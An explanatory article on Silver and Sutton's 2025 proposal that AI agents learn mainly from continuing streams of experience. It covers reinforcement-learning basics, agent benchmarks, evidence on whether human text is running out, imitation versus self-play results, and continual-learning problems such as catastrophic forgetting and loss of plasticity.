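# Learning from streams of experience instead of human data: the 2025 proposal, its premises and its risks

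## What did Silver and Sutton propose in 2025?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, published in April 2025, the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton predicted that future artificial intelligence systems would learn mainly from experience, meaning data that a system produces by acting and observing what follows. The best-known systems of the time, the language models behind chatbots, learned mostly from material that people had produced, such as books, websites, worked examples and ratings of answers. Silver and Sutton expected data from experience to eventually far exceed the amount of human data, and systems that learn from it to surpass people in many fields.

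The proposal comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn by trial and error to obtain more reward over time. One of the essay's examples, a health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices, illustrates the field's basic terms.

### Agents, rewards and policies

The assistant is the *agent*, the system that chooses actions. Everything outside it is the *environment*, including the user, the wristband and the gym. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, such as last night's sleep record or a message from the user, and chooses an *action*, such as suggesting an earlier bedtime. The environment then returns a new observation and a *reward*, a single number that scores how well things are going. Silver and Sutton would compute this number from signals like resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels. The agent's rule for choosing actions is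 its *policy*, and the agent learns by changing this policy to get more reward in the long run.

The long run needs a definition. In a set of lecture slides, *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton defines value as the discounted sum of future reward:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts. Suppose the assistant proposes a hard evening workout. The user sleeps badly that night (a reward of −1) and slightly better on each of the next ten nights (+0.3 each). The sum is about +0.76 if γ is 0.9, so the workout is worth proposing, but about −0.70 if γ is 0.5, so it is not. An agent cannot know these sums in advance, so it learns to predict them, and the learned prediction is called a *value function*.

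Sutton defines experience narrowly, as the sensations and actions of an agent's ordinary interaction with the world. This definition excludes supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labeled with the right answers, because it relies on special training data that the agent won't encounter in its normal work.

Language models fall largely on the other side of that line. Developers build one in two main stages. In *pretraining*, they run a neural network over a very large body of mostly human text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words), and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to make the word that came next more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. The next stage is *reinforcement learning from human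 feedback*, or RLHF. People rate the model's answers or pick the better of two, developers usually train a second network to predict those judgements, and its predictions then serve as the reward. RLHF therefore has an agent, actions and a reward, but Silver and Sutton object to the timing of the rating, which they call *human prejudgement*. For example, a doctor marks the health assistant's advice as good after reading it, before anyone has followed it.

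### The essay and its three eras

Silver was Sutton's doctoral student and later led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, as The Decoder reported in *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. They wrote the essay as a chapter for *Designing an Intelligence*, a book from MIT Press. The press was covering the preprint by 24 April 2025, when Crouse (2025) described it in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*. The essay is an eight-page position paper with no new experiments. Both men have since founded companies to pursue the idea, and Constantin (2026) reported on Sutton's in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

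Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, roughly the mid-2010s, researchers trained agents in games and other simulations with a clear reward. The agents reached or passed human level at Go, chess, poker, StarCraft II and other tasks. But they did not move from closed problems with one precisely defined reward to the open-ended problems of ordinary life, where many things matter and no one has defined how to score them.

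In the era of human data, researchers got around that difficulty by training models on text. A large enough body of text contains examples of a very wide range of tasks, so a model trained on it acquires some competence at nearly all of them. Researchers therefore largely dropped the older methods. Silver and Sutton think the field lost an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself as a result. Their example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. In July 2026, the Yicai reporter 金 (2026) wrote in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* that Sutton was still disappointed with the previous eight years and hoped agents were reviving the abandoned approach.

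In the era of experience, AI systems would combine the breadth of language models with AlphaZero's ability to make discoveries. Silver and Sutton thought in 2025 that this era might already have begun. They pointed to AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, which started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. They also thought that existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was a sufficient foundation for the era.

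A chart in the essay shows this history as a curve that rises, falls and rises again. The curve's height suggests the share of the field's effort and computation devoted to reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton label the chart a sketch and give no data for it, so it illustrates their view of events but isn't evidence for that view.

Four changes, on their account, separate the coming era from the present one.

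- **Streams.** Language models have mostly handled short episodes, a question and its answer, and carried little or nothing from one episode to the next. An agent of the new sort would have one continuing stream of experience, lasting months or years, in which it could keep adapting and work towards distant goals.
- **Grounded actions and observations.** The agent would act on its environment and observe it directly, through software, sensors and instruments as well as through conversation.
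- **Grounded rewards.** The reward would come from measured consequences, such as the user's sleep, instead of an expert's opinion of the advice. Silver and Sutton, who had earlier defended the hypothesis that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, add a scheme for letting users steer which measurements count.
- **Planning from experience.** Agents would reason in ways they had found to work, without having to imitate human trains of thought. One means is a *world model*, a learned prediction of what will happen if the agent takes a given action, with which the health assistant could compare recommending a gym with recommending a podcast before it did either.

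### From text to instruments

The change in actions and observations comes first in practice because the other changes depend on it. If the health assistant were an ordinary chatbot, a user might tell it that she sleeps badly, get half a dozen suggestions, and end the conversation. The assistant would never observe whether she slept better, so a reward could not depend on that outcome and a world model could not learn to predict it.

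Silver and Sutton call this text channel *human-privileged* because it exists for exchanges with people. An agent confined to it can affect the world only through whoever reads its words. Animals, by contrast, communicate with one another through the same muscles and senses they use to act on and observe the rest of the world.

Language models had begun to do more than exchange text with people before 2025, in stages. They first learned to call APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another, largely from human examples of tool use. Coding agents then began to run the programs they had written and use the results, such as error messages, as feedback. This feedback comes from the agent's own actions in an environment, which is what the essay means by experience. In late 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI introduced prototypes that could operate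 a computer much as a person does, based on what appears on the screen.

Silver and Sutton expect agents to mix "human-friendly" actions, which go through the interfaces that people use, with "machine-friendly" actions, which run code or call APIs directly. Human-friendly actions make it easier for a user to follow along and join in. The health assistant might click through a gym's booking page while the user watches, and query her wristband's software every hour without troubling her. Agents can also interact with the physical world through digital interfaces. The essay's scientific agent monitors environmental sensors, operates a telescope remotely or controls a robotic arm in a laboratory. Such agents could explore and might find strategies that no person would think of, but Silver and Sutton concede that these agents would also give people fewer chances to intervene.

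Agents have become much better at using computers since those prototypes. The standard test is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks involving web applications, desktop software and files. A program checks the state of the computer after the agent finishes, so the agent gets no credit for merely claiming success. According to Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard of such tests, people completed 72.36% of the original tasks and the best early model completed 12.24%. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a version with standardised runs, and the leading agent system had reached 90.2%, according to the official results reproduced in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The human figure comes from the original version, so the comparison is rough, but agents have closed the gap with people that existed in 2024.

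Agents do less well on longer jobs. XLANG Lab's OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. Graders check many weighted points along the way, so each agent gets a partial score as well as a count of tasks completed in full. The best partial score in Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) was 46.7%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Yutori's own agent scored 45.5%. The table dates from early September 2026, and its official portion from June, so it probably understates what agents can do now.

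The ways the agents failed may stay relevant after their scores are out of date. *OSWorld2.0* found that basic screen control and coding were no longer the obstacle. Agents lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived in the middle of a task, guessed when they could have asked the user, and skipped checking their work. They struggled most when a task depended on a hidden fact about the situation that they had to work out. These are weaknesses in handling observations over time, and they would matter a good deal in a health assistant whose user mentions a knee injury in the third week of a training plan.

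High scores on either test also don't show how an agent acquired its skill. A model can operate a desktop well because its developers trained it on human demonstrations, and its weights can stay fixed while it works. The results up to late 2026 therefore support Silver and Sutton on the interface, since agents now act through the same software as people, but they don't show whether agents keep learning from what they do there.

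Trial and error breaks physical equipment, a problem that doesn't arise on a desktop. Manufacturers build conventional robots to carry out set instructions precisely, and such robots do not tolerate long experimentation. In the interview with 金, Sutton described a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, a joint project of his non-profit Openmind Research Institute and a Chinese company to develop robots that can survive months of trial and error instead of days. He compared those months to the years that small children spend learning to walk and grasp. The project suggests that in mid-2026 the hardware for learning by physical trial and error was still a research problem.

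### Two footnotes

Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, though summaries of the essay tend to treat them that way. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, and people are part of that experience. Likewise, an assistant's experience can include a user's report of how tired she felt after exercise or how bad her headache was. The report comes from a human, but it measures a consequence of the agent's action. A person's judgement counts as experience if it comes after the consequences, as when someone eats a cake and says it was dry. A nutritionist who approves the recipe on paper is prejudging it.

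In another footnote, Silver and Sutton count an agent as learning if it adapts "by any means". Its network's weights may change, or they may stay fixed while the agent responds to the results of its actions within its context, the text that a language model can take into account at one time. By this standard, a model that runs a program, reads the error message and writes a better version has learned from experience, even though its weights have not changed.

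This standard is generous. Any coding agent that responds to its own errors would meet it, so the claim that the transition has begun is easy to support. The proposal is still ambitious because it calls for long streams. An agent's adaptation within a context is lost when the context ends, unless something preserves it, and Silver and Sutton want information to carry across the agent's whole life.

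### Turing and "The Bitter Lesson"

The aim of building machines that learn from experience is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Alan Turing described to the London Mathematical Society the Automatic Computing Engine, a machine he was then designing. He imagined giving it instructions that could modify themselves as it ran. After a while they might have changed beyond recognition but still be doing worthwhile work, and the machine would then resemble a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added much more unaided. "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience," Turing said. Sutton quoted the remark in a conference talk in July 2026, according to 金 (2026) in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*.

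The rest of the lecture fits the 2025 proposal less well. Turing observed that human mathematicians have always had long training, which he likened to putting instructions into a machine, and that no one person adds very much to the body of knowledge. He saw no reason to expect more of a machine. He also wanted the machine to have contact with people so that it could adapt to their standards, and he suggested chess because the opponent's moves would provide that contact. That is close to the footnote about the dog.

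A more recent precursor is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from March 2019. Sutton (2019) looked back over seventy years of AI research and found a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough comes from a rival approach that applies far more computation to general methods, chiefly search and learning. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course some twenty years later, with learning by self-play added. Sutton also cited speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that researchers should build agents that can discover as people do, rather than building in what people have already discovered.

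The 2025 essay extends this argument from knowledge that programmers write in by hand to knowledge that a model absorbs from text. This requires the further premise that gains from human data level off as those from hand-built knowledge did, either because the supply runs out or because a system that learns from people cannot get far beyond them. The premise is needed because language models are themselves general learning methods that improve with computation. In 2019 Sutton counted "learning on huge training sets", which were recordings of people talking, among the reasons why speech recognition had improved so much.

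## Is human data running out, and does it cap what an AI can do?

The claim that human data is running out is separate from the claim that imitating humans limits what an AI can do, and either could be true without the other. Silver and Sutton wrote in April 2025 that developers in mathematics, coding and science had already used, or soon would use, most of the data sources that could improve a strong agent, and that progress from supervised learning on human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". They give no figures for the slowdown, so evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

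### How much text is left

The best-known forecasts come from the research group Epoch AI. In late 2022, its researchers expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. Their revised analysis, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), with a wide 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and allows for using good text more than once. If the trend at the time continued, developers would be training on the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if they overtrained their models. Overtraining means training a small model on more text than is most efficient, to get a model that takes little compute to run.

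Late 2026 falls inside that window, and developers do overtrain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that leading models are overtrained by up to a hundredfold and describe pretraining data in the hundreds of trillions of tokens, about the size of Epoch AI's estimate of the whole stock. Some of that data is synthetic, or written by models. New web pages are also a less dependable source of human writing than they used to be. Linford (2026), in *A third of the new web is now machine-written*, reported a Pew analysis of nearly half a million English-language pages, in which more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's launch showed signs of AI authorship.

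So fresh public text may well be running short roughly when predicted. That does not necessarily mean progress from it is slowing, because developers can also get more out of the text they already have.

### The loss figures of 2026

Pretraining has a direct measure of progress. A developer takes text that the model has not seen and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token before reading it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate": give the model the first three words and note the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Averaging over all N tokens in the test text gives the *loss*, also called log-perplexity:

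loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.99 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 37% on average (using the geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

Companies usually keep their models' losses private, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published them for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested all 13 on the same sample of its own code, which it had held out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wanted developers to adopt the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761 and an unreleased model reached 0.732, according to the Chinese technology outlet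 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of released models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the nonprofit evaluator METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Twelve days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Its shape is similar to OpenAI's, but it uses a different scale, so the levels are not comparable. Three successive Claude models from June 2024 to February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279. The loss then fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2, and an internal model had a loss of 0.225 in November.

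These records support the essay's claim about a slowdown more than the headline suggests. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a 2026 post on the AI blog Don't Worry About the Vase). Silver and Sutton wrote their essay in the middle of that period, but they wrongly inferred that the slowdown would last. That view was still common shortly before OpenAI's release. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, described a major expert review, published that month, which held that scaling was hitting limits.

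The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. The held-out sample is small, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and recent models train on more code, which would inflate their scores on a test made of code. The last objection looks weak, because Ivanov tested 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, and found that scores on all three rose and fell together. Anthropic's curve also makes it less likely that the bend comes from OpenAI's choice of test.

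### Where the gain came from

Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how much of the 2026 improvement came from data, algorithms or computation. Raschka wished OpenAI had plotted loss against the computation used in training, which would have helped answer this.

Anthropic has disclosed a little more. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, and his colleague Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, often much less. Sheer size is therefore not a good explanation at Anthropic. But Kaplan also says that Anthropic uses some of its computation for synthetic data, and "algorithmic progress" can easily include better ways of choosing or making data.

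In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the flat stretch had little to do with a shortage of text, and the steep one may not continue.

Patel and Han tried to separate the causes by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public body of text, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer text cut the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the text came from scrapes of the whole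 web, filtered by programs trained to pick out the pages that most improve a model. So much of the progress came from making better use of what people had already written. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the figure McCandlish mentioned, and Patel and Han think that careful selection may matter less for large models. They did not test synthetic data.

If the recent gains come from better use of human text, Silver and Sutton underestimated in their 2025 proposal how much models could still learn from it. If the gains come largely from text that ever stronger models generate, human data may be running out much as they said, and developers have found a substitute. Silver and Sutton expected any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data to fall behind as agents improved, but a procedure isn't fixed if each new model generates training data for the next.

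Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. The table lists OpenAI's loss figures alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Both columns come from 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
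| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason by large-scale reinforcement learning. With almost no change in loss, o1 gained 15.5 points over GPT-4o and o3 gained 22. Both also beat GPT-4.5, which was better at predicting text. Ivanov roughly estimates that capability at a given loss rose by 6.9 points a year among his 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. That is about 52% as fast as the best open models improved overall (95% interval 35% to 75%), so roughly half of the improvement came from something other than better prediction. The evidence supports Silver and Sutton's narrower complaint, which was about progress driven *solely* by human data.

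### The argument for a ceiling

Suppose that text never ran out. Silver and Sutton would still expect a system that learns only from people to stall. Their case, spread over several parts of the essay, comes to this:

1. A model in pretraining gets the best score by giving each continuation the probability with which people would write it. If most people get something wrong, the wrong answer is the best prediction.
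2. Human ratings don't help with this. When a rater undervalues a good idea, the model receives a low reward for it and learns to avoid it.
3. Neither kind of training compares an answer with what happens in the world, so neither can expose an error that everyone shares.
4. The model therefore inherits shared errors and has no way to find what nobody knows yet.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses history to illustrate how human data can limit an agent. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in objects. An agent trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, one from 300 years ago to Newtonian mechanics, and one from 50 years ago to quantum mechanics. People moved from each explanation to the next by forming hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds. The essay says that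 an agent unable to do this would be "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

Step 1 is less secure than it looks, because text contains more than people's opinions. A chemist who writes down a melting point has read it off an instrument. A model that must predict the number before seeing it does better by knowing chemistry than by knowing how chemists talk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did. Human records can also hold evidence that nobody has yet explained. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, but the explanation came only with Einstein's general relativity in 1915. This doesn't show that training to predict text would ever lead a model to such a theory, and the records of 5,000 years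 ago would have given it much less evidence to work with.

### Go: human games against self-play

DeepMind ran a fairly clean test of imitation in 2017. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself. For comparison, they trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players in games from an online Go server. Both networks played with a search program that looked ahead through possible moves.

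The human-trained player was stronger at first, but within 24 hours the self-taught player was beating it, and it kept improving. The human-trained network was still better at predicting professionals' moves, even though it played worse, as one would expect from steps 1 and 4 of the ceiling argument.

At each position, AlphaGo Zero's search examined many continuations and usually found a better move than the network would have picked on its own. The researchers then trained the network to choose that move and to predict the game's winner. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. The training data therefore kept improving, unlike a fixed archive of human games.

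The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the *kind* of data, because the archive was fixed while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. Go also suits the method unusually well because its rules provide an exact simulator and an undisputed winner, which the questions in the essay's historical example lack.

### Chess: a pupil better than its teachers

A 2024 result, however, suggests that a model trained only on human data can outperform the people who produced it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues trained language-model-style networks on chess games from the website Lichess, using only players below a certain rating. The networks learned only to predict the next move, without search, self-play or any reward for winning. The network trained on players rated up to 1,000 played at roughly 1,500, and the one trained on players rated up to 1,300 also surpassed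 the players it had learned from.

It worked only when the researchers made the network choose its most probable moves. To see why, suppose that in some position each player finds the right move 40% of the time and makes each of six different blunders 10% of the time. A network that predicts these players perfectly learns those percentages. If it picks moves in proportion to them, it plays no better than the players. A setting called *temperature*, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5 the right move's share rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%, and it approaches 100% as T approaches zero.

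The network's move is in effect a vote among the players it learned from. They make different mistakes, so the votes for wrong moves are split and the right move wins. The network can therefore play better than any one of them.

If 60% of players instead fall for the same trap and 40% see through it, the majority vote goes to the trap. A network at low temperature then makes that mistake every time, which makes it worse than its average teacher in that position. Averaging removes errors that players make individually, but it makes an error more frequent when most players share it. This may be why the network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, since Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of those stronger players.

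*Transcendence* therefore refutes the simple version of the ceiling, that an imitator can be no better than the best person it imitates. It does not refute the example of 5,000 years ago, because a majority vote can't correct a belief in spirits that nearly everyone holds.

Imitators have another advantage beyond voting, since one model can learn from specialists who have never read each other's work and could come to know more than any person. Some discoveries may need only a fact from one field and a method from another, so the model could reach conclusions that no person had drawn, though it would still depend on facts that somebody had recorded.

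### Mathematics in 2026

Silver and Sutton listed new theorems among the insights that existing human data cannot capture. AI systems first trained on human text have since proved important theorems. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. From the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

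These results show that a system built on human text can go beyond what people already know. Silver and Sutton claimed only that imitation *in isolation* was unlikely to become superhuman across many important subjects. The 2026 mathematics results do not test that claim, because the companies use reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things, and Anthropic runs thousands of environments for it, according to 机器之心.

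How much each stage contributes is in dispute. Pachocki holds that the techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and he ties the mathematical results to a particular level of loss. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 at nearly constant loss suggests that reinforcement learning does more than harness that intelligence. A better test would give the same open problems to one base model before and after reinforcement learning, and then apply the same reinforcement learning to a weaker base model. The published loss curves do not include this comparison. They also do not show how much of the pretraining text was synthetic, so even the loss of 0.76 cannot be taken as a measure of what a model can learn from human data alone.

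Mathematics is also where the ceiling argument was weakest to begin with. A new theorem follows from axioms already in the textbooks, so a system can find it by reasoning alone, however hard that is. But if no existing record settles a question about a drug or a material, a person or an agent has to run an experiment.

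## What does it take to learn from one unbroken stream?

An agent that runs its own experiments gets its data one moment at a time, and each action affects what it can observe next. Silver and Sutton want the agent to continue for months or years without a restart. Most reinforcement learning relies on restarts, so researchers have had to change how they describe the problem, measure success and train neural networks.

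### A history that only grows

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, treat an agent's whole life as a single history of actions and observations. With the rewards written in, the history after t steps is

hₜ = a₁, o₁, r₁, a₂, o₂, r₂, …, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ

The environment responds to the agent's next action with a new observation, whose probability may depend on that action and on anything in this history. An agent can't take all of that into account, so it condenses the history into a summary, called its *state*. Its policy chooses an action for each state, and a learning rule revises the policy as the history grows.

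The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next situation depends only on the present one and the agent's action. Researchers usually divide the interaction into episodes, such as games of Go, which start from a known position and end with a total reward. They train the agent on many episodes, then stop its learning and test it on more.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) emphasise in *Position* that an agent in a stream can never return to an earlier history. A Go program can go back to a position and play a different move, but the health assistant can't find out how its user would have slept last Tuesday if it had suggested something else. Some mistakes are also permanent, such as a training plan that ruins the user's knee.

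Researchers also lose independent samples. They can estimate a program's win rate to within about three percentage points from a thousand separate games, because no game affects another. A thousand days with one user are not independent, because earlier days can affect later ones. If she sleeps better in June, the reason may be the assistant's advice in May, the long evenings, or that she was already well rested.

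A stream also has no final score. In episodic tasks, researchers can compare agents by averaging their total reward over many episodes, but a stream has no end at which to add up the rewards, and nobody can restart it to estimate an average. It has no separate test phase either. Bowling and Elelimy treat all past experience as training and all future experience as testing.

They propose judging an agent by its *deviation regret* instead. For each moment the agent actually reached, one compares its expected discounted reward over a fixed period with what it could have expected after some systematic change to its policy:

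regret = average over t of [return from hₜ with the changed policy − return from hₜ with the agent's own policy]

If the regret shrinks to zero for every change considered, the agent is adapting well to the situations it meets. An agent that acts with enough randomness can estimate both returns from its own data. Bowling and Elelimy concede that the measure can't be used to rank agents, because two agents with different histories have faced different situations, and this is a serious drawback in a field that tracks progress with leaderboards.

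### Temporal-difference learning

An agent in an endless stream can't wait for the end before it learns. *Temporal-difference learning*, which Sutton introduced in 1988, lets it learn after every step. The agent keeps a value function V, its prediction of the discounted future reward from each state, and corrects it as follows:

1. In state s, the agent has a prediction, V(s).
2. It acts, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′.
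3. It forms a better-informed estimate of what s was worth: the reward it has just received plus the discounted prediction from the new state, r + γV(s′).
4. It subtracts the old prediction from this estimate. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*.
5. It adds a fraction α of the error, called the *step size*, to the old prediction.

In one line:

V(s) := V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose the health assistant's user has a sore knee and has stopped running, and the assistant gives this state a value of V(s) = 2. It suggests seeing a physiotherapist, and she books an appointment. Her sleep and heart rate haven't changed yet, so r = 0, but the new state has a value of V(s′) = 5. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and the old prediction rises to 2 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 2.25.

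The error is positive although the reward was zero. In *actor-critic* methods, the same error also changes the policy, so the assistant becomes more likely to suggest a physiotherapist in similar circumstances. If the new state had been worth only 1, the error would have been −1.1 and the suggestion would have become less likely. An agent can therefore learn to take the kind of step Silver and Sutton have in mind, which brings no immediate benefit, or even does some harm at first, but helps in the long run. They credit the method with superhuman play in backgammon, and they complain that RLHF bypassed value functions by relying on human experts' estimates.

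More distant goals require a chain of such predictions. For example, an assistant that teaches Spanish might have an exam two years away as its only reward. When a pupil passes, the value of the state just before the exam rises. The next time a pupil reaches that state, the value of the preceding state rises too, and after many repetitions the predictions extend back to the first months of study. A good week of practice then produces a positive error immediately. This works only if the discount is mild. With one step a day, a reward two years away is worth almost nothing at γ = 0.9, but keeps about 48% of its value at γ = 0.999.

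But a single pupil takes the exam only once or twice, so one stream may not contain the repetitions that the chain needs. The agent has to generalise from similar situations, such as earlier tests or other pupils, or use a world model to shorten the process. Errors can also spread, because the estimate r + γV(s′) includes V(s′), which is itself a prediction and may be wrong.

A real agent encounters too many states to store a separate value for each. Instead, it uses a neural network to compute V, and often another for the policy, so that what it learns in one state carries over to others through shared weights. These networks cause the main obstacles to learning from a stream.

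### Catastrophic forgetting

A network that learns something new can lose what it knew before, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. A small model shows why. Suppose the assistant predicts how energetic its user will feel after a workout by adding two weights. The weight for exercise is 1, and the weight for time of day is 1 for mornings and 0 for evenings. The assistant correctly predicts 2 for a morning workout and 1 for an evening one.

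In winter she exercises only in the evening, and her score drops to 0. Ordinary training divides the correction equally between the two weights involved, so the exercise weight falls to 0.5 and the evening weight to −0.5. The evening prediction is now correct, but the prediction for a morning workout has fallen to 1.5, even though the assistant has received no new data about morning workouts.

Developers can avoid this by training on old and new data together. But an agent learning from a single stream can train only on evening workouts all winter, unless it has stored data from earlier workouts.

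In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Part of his cure is to give every weight its own step size, which the network also learns. In the example, a tiny step size for the exercise weight would leave nearly all of the correction to the evening weight, so the morning prediction would stay close to 2. The other part is to keep adding new, randomly initialised units to the network.

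Sutton hopes to combine the two over the next couple of years, so the solution is still a research plan. Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company, Oak Lab, said that developers could not apply these algorithms to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it also learned how to learn. Elsayed and Mahmood's *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) describes a less radical approach that protects useful weights from drastic changes.

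### Loss of plasticity

A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn anything new, even if it still has all the old data. This is called *loss of plasticity*. The most thorough demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper that Sutton co-wrote.

In one experiment, researchers paired up the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, a network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning. Networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and some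 did worse.

In another test, a larger network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. At first its earlier training helped, and it beat networks trained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting can't explain the decline because the researchers kept training the network on the old categories throughout, so the test also gives no evidence about how to prevent forgetting.

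For reinforcement learning, they used a simulated ant-like robot and PPO, a standard algorithm that developers also use to train language models from human feedback. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the robot walked worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, the robot improved for only about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing in every episode. A network can lose plasticity even in an unchanging environment because the agent's own behaviour keeps changing the data it learns from.

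Most of the units in the robot's network had become dormant, and its weights had kept growing. Ordinary training, or *backpropagation*, starts from random weights and then only adjusts them to reduce error, so the variety of the random start gradually disappears. Dohare and colleagues restore some of it with an algorithm called *continual backpropagation*, which keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes:

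score := 0.99 × score + 0.01 × |the unit's output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

Every so often, the algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The zero weights keep the new unit from disturbing what the network already does, but they also give it a score of zero, so the algorithm exempts it from replacement for a set number of updates. In the 100-category test, the algorithm replaced only about one of the 512 units in the network's last layer every 200 updates.

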